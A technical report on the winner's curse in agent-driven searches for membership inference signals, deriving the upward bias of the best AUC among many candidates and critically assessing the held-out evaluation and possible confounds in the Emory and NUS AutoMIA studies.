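# The winner's curse in automatically discovered membership inference attacks

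## Why the best of many attack signals scores too high

A membership inference attack is a test that guesses whether an item, such as a text or an image, was in a model's training data. Items in the training data are called members, and all other items are non-members. Shokri and colleagues introduced these attacks in 2017 to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) lists further uses: detecting copyrighted works, tracing where data came from, and checking that a developer has removed an item from a model as promised.

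Membership inference attacks rely on traces that training leaves in a model. A model often assigns higher confidence, or a lower loss (the penalty for predicting an item badly), to items it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that these traces are faint in large language models and vision-language models because developers train them on enormous datasets for only a few passes, so the models overfit less and members look much like non-members.

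An attack has two stages. First, the attacker queries the model with each item and records the output. Depending on the attacker's access, this may be only the generated text, or it may include the logits, the model's raw scores for every possible next token. Second, a function turns the output into one number, the signal. A higher signal means the item is more likely a member. One simple signal is how well the model predicts the text. Another is the number of short word sequences that the model's continuation shares with the real one. Small changes to the function can matter a lot. Tran and colleagues give the example of Min-K%++, which only adds a calibration factor to an older signal, Min-K%, and performs significantly better.

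### Scoring a signal

The usual score for a signal is its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn member gets a higher signal than a randomly drawn non-member. The estimate is an average over all pairs of a member and a non-member, counting 1 when the member has the higher signal, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. A signal that amounts to guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Because only the ordering of the items matters, the signal can be on any scale and follow any distribution.

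In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The AUC over the 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal image was 0.893. Membership inference attacks on language models rarely come close to that AUC. When Tran and colleagues tested a published attack based on word-sequence overlap against Pythia 1.4B, it reached 0.547 on ArXiv papers.

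The AUC averages over all thresholds, but an auditor who wants to accuse a developer of using a particular book cares only about the thresholds that make false accusations rare. The second common score is therefore the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of members flagged when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% (or 5%) of non-members. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discuss the same index for medical tests and show how to put confidence limits on it. The two scores can disagree. Against the model OPT 7B, the word-sequence attack had a higher AUC on PubMed texts (0.676) than on GitHub code (0.620), but at 1% FPR it flagged 1.2% of the PubMed members and 11.2% of the GitHub members.

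### From one signal to a hundred

For most of the field's history, researchers thought of a signal, coded it and tested it. Language-model agents can now test many signals in one search. Emory AutoMIA, the system that Tran and colleagues built at Emory University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is limited to 100 signals and two hours per search. *AutoMIA* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system of the same name from the National University of Singapore, here called NUS AutoMIA. It queries the target model once, stores the outputs for members and non-members, and scores several new signals on those outputs in every round, so each extra signal takes little extra compute. A researcher with one idea has one noisy score to report, but someone running an agent can pick the highest of a hundred. That highest score tends to be too high, even when each of the hundred is right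 on average.

This problem predates agents, since human researchers also try variants and rarely publish the count. Tran and colleagues observe that the field does not require a held-out test set for human-designed signals, because it assumes they generalise beyond the data their designers used. The problem can also arise without new signals. In *InferPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that only runs existing attacks, at an average cost of $0.627 a run, and measured its success at membership inference by the highest attack accuracy. Agents increase the scale of the search, but they also leave a log from which one can at least count the attempts.

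### How noisy an AUC is

A measured AUC depends on which items happened to be in the evaluation set. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a worthless signal, every ordering of members and non-members is equally likely, and with $n_M$ members and $n_N$ non-members the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_M+n_N+1}{12\,n_M\,n_N}}.$$

For a signal with some other true AUC $\theta$, Hanley and McNeil give

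$$\mathrm{SE}(\theta)=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_M-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_N-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_M\,n_N}}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random members both score above one random non-member, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random member scores above two random non-members. Both depend on how the signal values are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution makes little difference. They recommend the values for exponential distributions, $Q_1=\theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2=2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$. At $\theta=0.5$ both equal one third, and the long formula reduces to the short one.

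With 250 members and 250 non-members, the standard error of the measured AUC is 0.026 at a true AUC of 0.5, 0.023 at 0.7 and 0.014 at 0.9. (These figures, and the worked examples and table below, are this report's own calculations.) Such a set contains 62,500 pairs of a member and a non-member, but each item appears in 250 of them, so the pairs are far from independent and the precision is that of a few hundred items. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

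### The winner's curse

Now suppose that an agent has proposed $K$ signals and all of them are worthless. Each has a true AUC of 0.5. On a set of a few hundred items the measured value of signal $k$ is close to

$$\hat A_k = 0.5+\sigma Z_k,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $Z_k$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the highest measured AUC is 0.5 plus $\sigma$ times the largest of $K$ such draws, so on average

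$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \hat A_k\Big]=0.5+\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normals. It has no simple closed form, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it: 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred, 2.75 for two hundred. A popular shortcut, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, is too high at these sizes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives 1.67 for four candidates where the right value is 1.03.

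With 250 members, 250 non-members and 100 signals that carry no information about membership, the best signal therefore has an expected AUC of $0.5+0.0258\times2.508$, or about 0.565. That is higher than the published ArXiv attack's AUC of 0.547. On a fresh set of items, the same signal would average 0.5.

This upward bias in the top-scoring candidate's measured score is called the winner's curse. The phrase comes from a 1971 paper on oil-lease auctions by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three employees of the oil company Arco, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*. They argued that the highest bidder for a tract tends to have overvalued it, even if the bidders' estimates are correct on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, extended the argument to any analysis that ranks options by estimated value and picks the top one. The maximum is a convex function,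 so by Jensen's inequality the expected maximum of several unbiased estimates is at least the maximum of the true values, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) sets out for randomised experiments. Good luck on one signal counts in full toward the maximum, but bad luck on it mostly drops out because another signal takes first place.

The table gives the expected AUC of the best of several worthless signals. The first three columns of results assume independent errors.

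| Members + non-members | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 200 | Best of 100, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 50 | 0.589 | 0.645 | 0.659 | 0.565 |
| 250 + 250 | 0.540 | 0.565 | 0.571 | 0.529 |
| 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.520 | 0.532 | 0.535 | 0.514 |

The number of items matters more than the number of signals. At 250 of each class, going from 100 signals to 200 adds 0.006 to the expected winner, whereas quadrupling the items halves the whole bias. (An agent that is free to reverse a signal, turning an AUC of 0.44 into 0.56, gets two chances from each idea, so its hundred signals belong roughly in the column for two hundred.)

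### Shared items shrink the bias

We can't assume that errors are independent in an agent's search, because the agent scores every signal on the same items. If the non-members in the set are unusually hard to predict, every signal based on prediction quality will score too high. Hanley and McNeil addressed this case in a follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). Two AUCs from the same patients have correlated errors, and the size of the correlation depends on how closely the two sets of ratings agree. Errors on a shared set can therefore be nearly independent for two signals that rank the items in unrelated ways, but not for variants of one idea, which rank them similarly.

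To see the effect, split each error into a part $C$ that all signals share and a part $Z_k$ of the signal's own, so that any two errors have correlation $\rho$:

$$\hat A_k = 0.5+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\;C+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;Z_k\right).$$

The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest. That depends only on the individual parts, and the expected highest score becomes $0.5+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_K$. At $\rho=0.8$ the square root is 0.447, and the expected highest score in the 100-signal example falls from 0.565 to about 0.529.

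The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, so 0.529 should not be treated as the right correction for a real search. Hu and Tang measured the same split between shared and individual errors for rewrites of a language model's instructions. Individual errors made up 44% to 60% of the error variance, which implies correlations between about 0.4 and 0.56. They measured accuracy gains over a common starting instruction, so this range may not apply to AUCs. At a correlation of 0.5, the example gives 0.546. Designers want a search to cover a wide range of signals, but a search that does so will have lower correlations and a larger bias.

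Correlation also does not remove the error that the signals share. At $\rho=0.8$ this error has a standard deviation of 0.023, so a particular search set can still raise or lower all hundred scores by that much. A published result comes from one search set, so the shared error does not average to zero as it would over many.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how sharing test items affects the winner's score. They scored eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter language model on 4,000 MMLU-Pro questions to get a "true" accuracy for each, then repeatedly picked a winner from small samples. When all eight shared the same 64 questions, the winner's score overstated the best true accuracy by 3.09 percentage points. When each had eight questions of its own, the overstatement was 18.87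 points. Sample size explains only part of that gap, because using an eighth of the questions multiplies the standard error by about 2.8, while the overstatement grew by a factor of 6.1. The only exception to positive correlation in their data was a pair of classifiers with negatively correlated scores, in a pool of 16 small classifiers.

Their theorems also give a check on the normal approximation. Without any assumption about the shape of the noise, the expected maximum of 100 independent errors with equal variance can be as high as $\sqrt{99/2}$, or 7.0 standard errors, nearly three times the normal value of 2.5. But their experiments compared only up to 16 candidates, where the limit is much closer to the normal value. In those experiments, the expected maximum of independent errors was a median of 75% of the limit. The median ratio of the measured bias to the normal model's prediction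 rose from 0.60 with 16 items to 0.96 with 1,024. The normal formula is therefore a reasonable guide for AUCs on several hundred items, but it may well overstate the bias when there are very few.

### When some signals are real

A hundred worthless signals is the worst case. If one signal is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit and needs no luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for a choice among three alternatives whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. With equal true values, the winner disappoints by 0.85 on average. With the true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at three it is 0.07. (The correction was needed because a simulation error in the original paper had made the curse fade much too fast, to 0.22 at one standard deviation.)

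The same happens in the running example. If one signal has a true AUC of 0.60 and the other 99 are worthless, with independent errors and 250 items in each class, the real signal scores highest about nine times in ten. The ​winner's score then overstates its true AUC by about 0.01 on average, down from 0.065. Searching by AUC can therefore find a good signal and still overstate how good it is. In the MMLU-Pro experiment with 64 shared questions, the chosen configuration was on average only 0.44 points worse than the best one available, although its reported accuracy was 3.09 points too high.

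How close a search is to the worst case depends on the spread of the true AUCs, which the noisy scores obscure. Searches for membership inference attacks on large models are probably fairly close to it, because the traces of membership are faint and many signals will have true AUCs within a standard error or two of one another.

The low-FPR score is inflated more. With 250 non-members, an FPR of 1% allows two false alarms, so the third-highest non-member score sets the threshold, and a single unusual non-member can move it. A worthless signal then catches 1.2% of members on average, and the best of 100 independent worthless signals catches about 4.6%. Someone who compares that figure with the nominal 1% would wrongly conclude that the attack finds members at more than four times the rate of chance.

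### What a held-out set buys

The standard remedy is to set aside some labelled items, called the held-out set, before the search begins, and to score the winner on them once. The items that guide the search form the search set. The winner's inflation is its score on the search set minus its score on the held-out set.

The reason this works is short. Call the winning signal $I$. Its identity depends on the search set, with all the luck in it. The held-out items are a separate random draw and had no part in making $I$ the winner. For any particular signal $i$, the held-out AUC averages to the true AUC $A_i$, and learning that $i$ won the search changes nothing about the held-out items, so

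$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A^{\text{held-out}}_I \mid I=i\big]=A_i.$$

Scoring the winner on a held-out set removes the inflation no matter how many signals the agent tried, how correlated their errors were, or whether it wrote each one after studying the scores of the last. In the 100-signal example, the winner scores 0.565 on the search set and averages 0.5 on the held-out set. Statisticians have also developed corrections that need no fresh data, but they require knowing more about how the search went.

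The held-out score is unbiased but can still be imprecise. With 250 members and 250 non-members, its standard error is 0.026, so a winning signal with no predictive power will score above 0.526 about one time in six. Moving items to the held-out set also leaves fewer for the search, which makes the search noisier. The held-out score is an unbiased estimate of the winning signal's AUC, but that signal may not be the best in the list. On average the score slightly underestimates the best available AUC, because the search sometimes picks a lucky signal over a better one. Viakhirev and colleagues show that the same upper limits apply to this shortfall and to the winner's upward bias.

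All of this assumes that the choice of winner does not depend on the held-out items, an assumption that is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose a team runs ten searches with different settings, scores each winner once on the same held-out set, and publishes the best. Each evaluation is sound on its own, but the team has used the held-out items to choose among the winners. If all ten winners are worthless and their errors are independent, the published AUC averages 0.540, the same as if the team had picked the best of ten on a search set.

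Selection can inflate the score of even a single candidate, if the researcher keeps it only when it scores well. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard error. Measured on fresh items, its estimated effect is right on average. But if the developer accepts the change only when the estimate is positive, the accepted estimates are too high by about 1.53 standard errors on average. Similarly, a researcher who tests a worthless signal on 250 held-out items in each class, and reports it only when its AUC exceeds 0.5, will report an AUC of 0.521 on average.

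An agent can spoil a held-out set faster than a person can. If its operator sees a disappointing held-out score and sends the agent back for another round with a hint about what went wrong, the held-out items will have influenced the next winner. They are then part of the search set, even if they are still labeled as held-out, and an unbiased score for the new winner requires items that have not influenced anyone's choices.

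## Emory AutoMIA: one hundred signals per run, reported on the unused half

Tran and colleagues, who released the Emory AutoMIA paper in March 2026 and revised it in September, ran each search on half of the labelled items and reported scores from the other half. Picking the best of a hundred signals should therefore not have inflated their results. But the unused half has only a few hundred items in most of their experiments, so some of the gains are much more certain than others, and the largest ones may come from something other than membership.

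### How the search runs

A user provides the system with code that loads the target model, queries it and scores a signal, plus a description of the one function the agents must write. In the experiments on ordinary language models, this function receives a text, split into its first 70% and last 30%, and 100 continuations that the target model generated from the first part. It returns one number. The agents cannot change the queries or see logits.

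Every third design comes from an agent called the Explorer, which looks for untried ideas. It reads a few random earlier attempts, describes a new signal in plain English, and retrieves the most similar attempts from a shared database. A novelty judge (another call to the same language model) then accepts the design, returns it for changes, or rejects it so that the Explorer starts again.

The remaining designs come from the Exploiter, which modifies signals that have already done well. It draws a parent from the top $K$ attempts with probability

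$$P(i)=\frac{|\mathrm{AUC}_i-0.5|}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}|\mathrm{AUC}_j-0.5|},$$

so it picks a parent with an AUC of 0.70 four times as often as one with 0.55. It also reads the parent's ancestors and siblings before writing a child. (The pseudocode in the appendix is slightly different. There, the Exploiter first draws a family of related signals and then one signal from it, and an AUC below 0.5 gets no weight.)

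Both kinds of design then go through the same steps. A Programmer turns the description into Python, and an Executor runs it for up to five minutes. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the Programmer for another try. An Analyzer then writes up to 300 words on why the signal did well or badly, and the design, code, scores and analysis go into the database. About 15–20% of designs never run successfully. The two-hour limit allows an average of 72 seconds for each of the 100 designs, so some searches may have scored fewer than 100.

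In the main experiments, the agents don't know which model or dataset they are attacking, and they learn about the search half only from scores. Later signals can still adapt to the particular items in that half through those scores, which is why reporting on the other half matters.

### What the split protects

Tran and colleagues define the goal of a search as finding the signal that scores highest on the search half. They then use the test half to score the signal the search found and two competitors. One is OpenEvolve, an open-source version of the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve. It got the same language model and the same 100 iterations, but it passes along only code and scores, without the written ideas. The other is the word-sequence attack from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025). For each continuation,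 this attack computes the share of words in the real ending that belong to a matching word sequence, and uses the highest share as the signal. Nobody chose this signal using the test half, so its score there is also free of selection bias.

The lack of held-out tests that Tran and colleagues note for human-designed signals is less of a concern with this competitor. Hallinan and colleagues fixed their settings on a separate 5% validation set before they computed any test results. They tuned rival methods the same way, for example by trying six values of the percentage in Min-K%. A validation set that small makes the choice of settings unreliable. For a sample the size of their 1,800 texts from the Pile, a large public text collection, it would contain about 90 items, and the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 would be 0.06. But because the validation items are separate from the test items,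 a noisy choice can only make the chosen signal worse and doesn't inflate its test score.

The human signal may have been at a slight disadvantage for another reason. Hallinan and colleagues prompted the model with the first half of each text, which worked best in their tests on books with a fixed token budget. The Emory experiments used the first 70%, which left a shorter ending to match. But they also sampled 100 continuations, where Hallinan and colleagues mostly used 50, and more continuations tend to help. All the methods used the same continuations, so the comparison is a fair test of the signals, but it doesn't show how well the published attack would do with its own settings.

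### How many standard errors wide the gains are

For ordinary language models, Tran and colleagues used MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile. The target models were Pythia 1.4B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, and Meta's OPT 7B. AutoMIA beat the human signal in most cases and consistently beat OpenEvolve. According to the abstract, the improvement was up to 0.18 in AUC.

To calculate the standard error of a gain, we need the number of test items, which we can infer from the true-positive rates. If a test half has $n$ members, every true-positive rate must be a whole number divided by $n$. The rates for GitHub code include 0.112, 0.134, 0.209, 0.299 and 0.351, which are 15, 18, 28, 40 and 47 out of 134. For ArXiv papers, 0.177 and 0.285 are 44 and 71 out of 249, and no whole number out of 250 gives either rate. So the test halves probably held 134 and 249 members. The number of non-members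 is harder to infer, so the figures below assume it was the same.

The two signals share their test items, so the standard error of the gain includes a term for correlated errors:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat A_1-\hat A_2)=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}.$$

Computing the correlation $\rho$ would require every item's score under both signals, so the table instead shows results for independent errors and for a correlation of 0.5. The individual standard errors come from Hanley and McNeil's formula.

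| Texts and target model | Human signal | AutoMIA | Gain | Gain in standard errors, ρ = 0 | Gain in standard errors, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, Pythia 1.4B | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.183 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| ArXiv, OPT 7B | 0.54 | 0.703 | 0.16 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| GitHub, Pythia 1.4B | 0.664 | 0.750 | 0.086 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GitHub, OPT 7B | 0.620 | 0.652 | 0.032 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Sampling noise can't plausibly explain the ArXiv gains. "Up to 0.18" is the largest of several test-half gains, so it is subject to a small winner's curse too, but the second ArXiv gain is nearly as large. The GitHub gain on Pythia is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The GitHub gain on OPT could easily be zero, because even with a correlation of 0.8 it would be only 1.5 standard errors above zero.

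The gains at low false-positive rates call for more caution. Against OPT on ArXiv, the share of members caught at 1% FPR rose from 0.02 to 0.1, or from roughly 5 members to 25. The threshold depends on the third-highest non-member score on ArXiv and the second-highest on GitHub, so a different draw of non-members could change these rates a lot.

### What the best ArXiv signal measures

The signal behind the largest gain, 0.547 to 0.730 on ArXiv with Pythia, compares texts by edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of words that turns one text into another. For efficiency, the code stops counting at 10. If $|a|$ is the number of words in text $a$, the normalised distance is

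$$\hat d(a,b)=\frac{\min(\mathrm{ED}(a,b),\,10)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

Call the real ending $y$ and the 100 continuations $g_1,\dots,g_{100}$. The signal combines two quantities:

$$S_1=1-\operatorname*{median}_i\,\hat d(g_i,y),\qquad S_2=1-\operatorname*{median}_{i<j}\,\hat d(g_i,g_j),\qquad f=\sqrt{S_1S_2}.$$

$S_1$ is high when a typical continuation is close to the real ending, and $S_2$ is high when the continuations are close to one another. The signal combines them because a model that has memorised a text should reproduce it consistently. Their geometric mean is low when either quantity is low, which should avoid flagging a text merely because it is easy to continue in one predictable way.

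The cap undermines this idea on all but very short endings. If a real ending and the model's continuations are each 60 words long and have nothing in common with one another, the distances without the cap would be close to 60 and the signal close to 0. With the cap, each distance is 10, each normalised distance is 10/60, and the signal is 0.83. For 150-word texts with nothing in common, the signal is 0.93. If the model has memorised a 60-word ending, so that a typical continuation is 4 edits from it and 6 edits from another continuation, the signal is 0.92, which is lower than for a 150-word text that the model hasn't memorised.

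So the signal depends only on the texts' word counts unless at least half of the continuations come within ten edits of the real ending or of one another. The human signal rewards even one good match, yet it separated members from non-members only weakly on ArXiv, so few texts are likely to meet that condition. Some of the AUC of 0.730 may therefore reflect a difference in length. Computing the AUC of the word counts alone on the test half would show how much.

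A second ArXiv signal, from a search on OPT, has a similar problem. The agent's idea was that failing to reproduce the rare words of a text indicates memorisation, which is backwards, and Tran and colleagues themselves call it perhaps counterintuitive. For an ending of $L$ words, the signal goes through the positions where a continuation has the wrong word and adds $L/c$ for each, where $c$ is the number of times the correct word occurs in the ending. Suppose that no position matches. A word that occurs $c$ times then contributes $c\times L/c=L$, and with $D$ different words in the ending, the total is

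$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{L}{c(y_i)}=L\times D.$$

This is a property of the real text, and anyone could compute it without querying a model. In practice some positions will match, but each match only subtracts from the total.

The way MIMIR filters its non-members gives reason to expect such differences. It takes members from the Pile's training data and non-members from the Pile's test data, which should be alike, but then removes non-members that share too many word sequences with members. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) lists three versions of MIMIR with different limits on this overlap, and Tran and colleagues do not say which one they used. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that existing attacks work better when non-members overlap little with members. This may be partly because removing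 the non-members most like the members leaves two groups with different kinds of text. Hallinan and colleagues' signal reached only 0.53 against Pythia 1.4B on a sample of MIMIR texts they drew from the whole Pile, while the same kind of signal reached 0.664 on the GitHub texts in the Emory experiments.

The OPT results are a stronger reason for doubt. MIMIR's labels record what was in the Pile's training data, but Meta used only some parts of the Pile for OPT, and its published list doesn't include ArXiv, PubMed or GitHub. Some of the same documents may have reached OPT through web pages, but for the most part OPT should have been trained on neither the "members" nor the "non-members" in these three sets. Memorisation is therefore a hard way to explain an AUC of 0.703 on ArXiv, or the human signal's 0.676 on PubMed and 0.620 on GitHub.

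Testing on a held-out half cannot reveal this kind of problem. If ArXiv members differ from non-members in length, they differ in both halves, so a signal that exploits the difference will keep its score on the held-out half. The 0.183 gain would probably recur on more texts from the same benchmark, but it may still be weak evidence of what Pythia memorized.

### A signal that did better away from home

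Tran and colleagues also tested whether a signal found on one model works on another. Their best GitHub signal for Pythia, which adds up weights for rare three-word sequences in the continuations, had an AUC of 0.750 on Pythia and 0.693 on OPT. A search run directly on OPT produced a signal that reached only 0.652, although one would expect it to do at least as well as the signal found on Pythia.

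Noise is enough to explain this. The difference of 0.041 is 0.9 standard errors if the errors are independent and 1.3 if their correlation is 0.5, so the two signals may be equally good on OPT. Even if the borrowed signal is better, the OPT search could have proposed it but ranked another signal higher. If the true AUCs are 0.693 and 0.652 and the search and test halves are the same size, the weaker signal would score higher on the search half about one time in five. With ten independent signals at 0.652, at least one would outscore the better signal about 60% of the time. The OPT search may also never have proposed the borrowed signal, because each search tries its own sequence of designs.

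The comparison also depends on both searches holding out the same GitHub items. If each search had its own random split, the Pythia search would have used about half of OPT's test items, and the 0.693 would not be a fully held-out score.

In the same experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the features behind the human signal. It reached 0.630 on Pythia, slightly below the human signal's 0.664, and 0.578 on OPT. They do not count such classifiers as direct competitors, because a classifier needs labelled members and non-members. But AutoMIA also needs them to compute each AUC. A search over short programs may, however, overfit less than a classifier with many features. An outside auditor using either approach would have to find a source of labelled members.

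Signals transferred less consistently between kinds of text. The best ArXiv signal worked well on mathematics, PubMed and Hacker News texts but not on GitHub code. Tran and colleagues conclude that models memorise different kinds of data differently and that attackers should search separately for each. If the signal mostly measures length, a simpler explanation is that members and non-members differ in length in only some of these sets.

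### Reasoning models

The September version includes an experiment on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The human-designed baseline comes from Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*. They ask a model for the next word of a passage and collect its visible reasoning, which tends to sound like confident recall when the passage is familiar and more hesitant when it isn't. To turn this into a signal, they convert each piece of reasoning into a vector and measure its position on a line. One end comes from reasoning about texts that most models know by heart, such as proverbs, and the other from reasoning about vague synthetic sentences that nobody could complete with confidence.

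AutoMIA raised the AUC from this signal's 0.777 to 0.827 on ArXiv papers and from 0.799 to 0.843 on books. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of members caught rose from 7.7% to 12.9% on the papers and from 8.2% to 18.5% on the books. Simpler signals did much worse; the length of the reasoning, for example, had an AUC of 0.507 on the papers.

Hu and colleagues built the two datasets, one with 1,065 passages from 55 ArXiv papers and the other with 6,112 passages from 184 books. If the Emory test set was half of the ArXiv passages, the published true-positive rates fit only one count of members, 379, which leaves about 154 non-members. The ArXiv gain of 0.050 is then 1.9 standard errors if the errors are independent and 2.6 if their correlation is 0.5. For the books, the gain of 0.044 would be about 4.1 standard errors if the 3,056 test passages were split evenly between members and non-members.

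These calculations treat passages as independent, but all the passages from one book share a membership label, an author, a subject and a style. If every passage from a book behaved identically, the data would contain only 184 independent items, and the gain on books would shrink to 1.0 standard error. The same calculation for 55 papers gives 0.6 standard errors. The correct values lie between these and the ones that assume independence, and a bootstrap that resamples whole books and papers would estimate them.

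A related problem is that Tran and colleagues describe the split only as half for the search and half for testing. If they divided the data by passage, most books would have passages in both halves, and a signal that responds to the characters or vocabulary of certain books would do well on the test half by recognizing those books rather than detecting membership. Keeping all of a book's passages in the same half would prevent this. Both gains may well be real, since they are in the same direction on two datasets, but the evidence is weaker than the number of passages suggests.

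### Ablations and the missing search scores

Tran and colleagues also removed parts of AutoMIA and ran it again. These ablations appear to use the test half. The full system's AUC against OPT on ArXiv is 0.703, which matches the 0.7 in the main results. Removing the written ideas lowered the AUC to 0.594, removing the Exploiter lowered it to 0.637, and removing the Explorer lowered it to 0.674. If the errors are independent, these drops are about 3.2, 1.9 and 0.9 standard errors. Those standard errors cover only the choice of test items. A second run of the same system would find a different signal, and a single run per version can't measure the variation this adds.

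Comparing versions on the test half can inflate the reported score only if the comparison influenced the design. Tran and colleagues tried several ratios of exploration to exploitation on ArXiv, found that one to two worked best, and used that ratio in all their experiments. They don't say which half supplied the scores. In the worst case, they chose the ratio on the test half. Suppose they compared five ratios there and kept the best. If all five were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would be too high by about 0.027. That is small next to a gain of 0.183, but it would matter for a gain as small as the one on GitHub with OPT.

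Tran and colleagues do not publish the winners' search-half scores next to their test scores, so the inflation is unknown, but theory allows a rough estimate of how large it could have been. If all hundred signals had been equally good, with independent errors and search and test halves of equal size, the winner's search score would have been about 0.056 too high on ArXiv with Pythia and 0.084 too high on GitHub with OPT. The second figure is more than twice the gain measured on the test half. Real signals differ in quality and have correlated errors, so the actual inflation was probably smaller.

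One of the image experiments shows a possible sign of this inflation. A search normally begins by scoring the human-designed signal, so the winner should do at least as well as that signal on the search half. On the test half of a set of Flickr photos, the winning signal for the text logits had an AUC of 0.719, and the human-designed one had 0.736. If so, the winner's lead shrank by at least 0.017 between the halves. That figure comes from one search and is within the noise for a test set of this size. The system's database already stores the search score of every signal, so anyone with the logs could calculate the inflation without running a new experiment.

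## NUS AutoMIA: the same signals before and after a held-out test

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published a comparison for NUS AutoMIA that the Emory results lack, between the winning signals' search scores and their held-out scores. They ran a search on half of a dataset and then scored five of the top signals on the other half, where the average AUC fell from 0.785 to 0.722. Their main results had no held-out half, so those AUCs are probably too high as well.

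### How the search differs from Emory's

The targets are three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter), which take images and text as input. The agents have more to work with than in Emory's main experiments, because each signal receives the probability that the model gave to every possible token at every position. One of the top signals, for example, is

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_j \log p(j\mid i)-\log p(y_i\mid i)\Big),$$

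where $y_i$ is the token that really occurs at position $i$ and $N$ is the number of positions. The gap is zero wherever the model's favourite token is the real one, so a low average suggests a member.

In each round, one agent writes several new signals, each with a formula, a rationale and a Python function. The system runs the code on the stored model outputs and computes a composite score,

$$Q=0.6\,\mathrm{AUC}+0.3\,\mathrm{Acc}+0.1\,\mathrm{TPR}_{5\%},$$

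where Acc is the accuracy at the best possible threshold and the last term is the share of members caught at 5% FPR. An extra 0.01 of AUC counts as much as catching another 6% of the members, so the AUC largely decides which signal wins.

A guidance agent then receives a table of the signals' names and scores. It ranks the signals, suggests why some did well, and recommends what to try next. The signals and their scores go into a strategy library, and in the next round the first agent reads the guidance along with three strong and two weak examples from the library. The guidance agent's table contains no standard errors, so the agent can end up explaining a lucky score and recommending variants of that signal.

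The prompt lists the well-known signals and forbids the agent from recreating them. The library also starts empty, whereas an Emory search normally starts with a human-designed signal, so the winner can be worse than the baselines.

Each search in the main experiments runs for ten rounds. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of signals per round, which is an input to the expected-maximum formula. The guidance prompt calls for the top three signals from each round, so a search probably scores at least 30 signals, and would score 100 if each round had ten.

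### The main results come from the search data

The method section describes only one "target dataset" and mentions no split. The true-positive rates in the main text experiments include 0.143, 0.177 and 0.517, which are 43, 53 and 155 out of 300. None of these rates would be possible with only half the members, or 150. An example from the strategy library has a rate of 0.1567, or 47 out of 300. The scores that guided the search and the scores in the main tables therefore both seem to come from all 300 members.

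The data come from VL-MIA, a benchmark that Li, Wu and colleagues built for these three models (*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024). Each text set has 600 items. The members are answers from the models' fine-tuning data, and GPT-4 wrote the non-members. There are also two image sets. One pairs 296 training images with images that DALL-E generated from their captions. The other has 300 training photos from Flickr and 300 newer ones, according to *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025).

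On text, the agent's winner beat the best of 20 hand-designed baselines in all six comparisons, but by very different amounts.

| Target model and text length | Best baseline | NUS AutoMIA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 32 words | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.001 |
| LLaVA, 64 words | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| MiniGPT-4, 32 words | 0.702 | 0.824 | 0.122 |
| MiniGPT-4, 64 words | 0.845 | 0.891 | 0.046 |
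| LLaMA-Adapter, 32 words | 0.791 | 0.828 | 0.037 |
| LLaMA-Adapter, 64 words | 0.616 | 0.778 | 0.162 |

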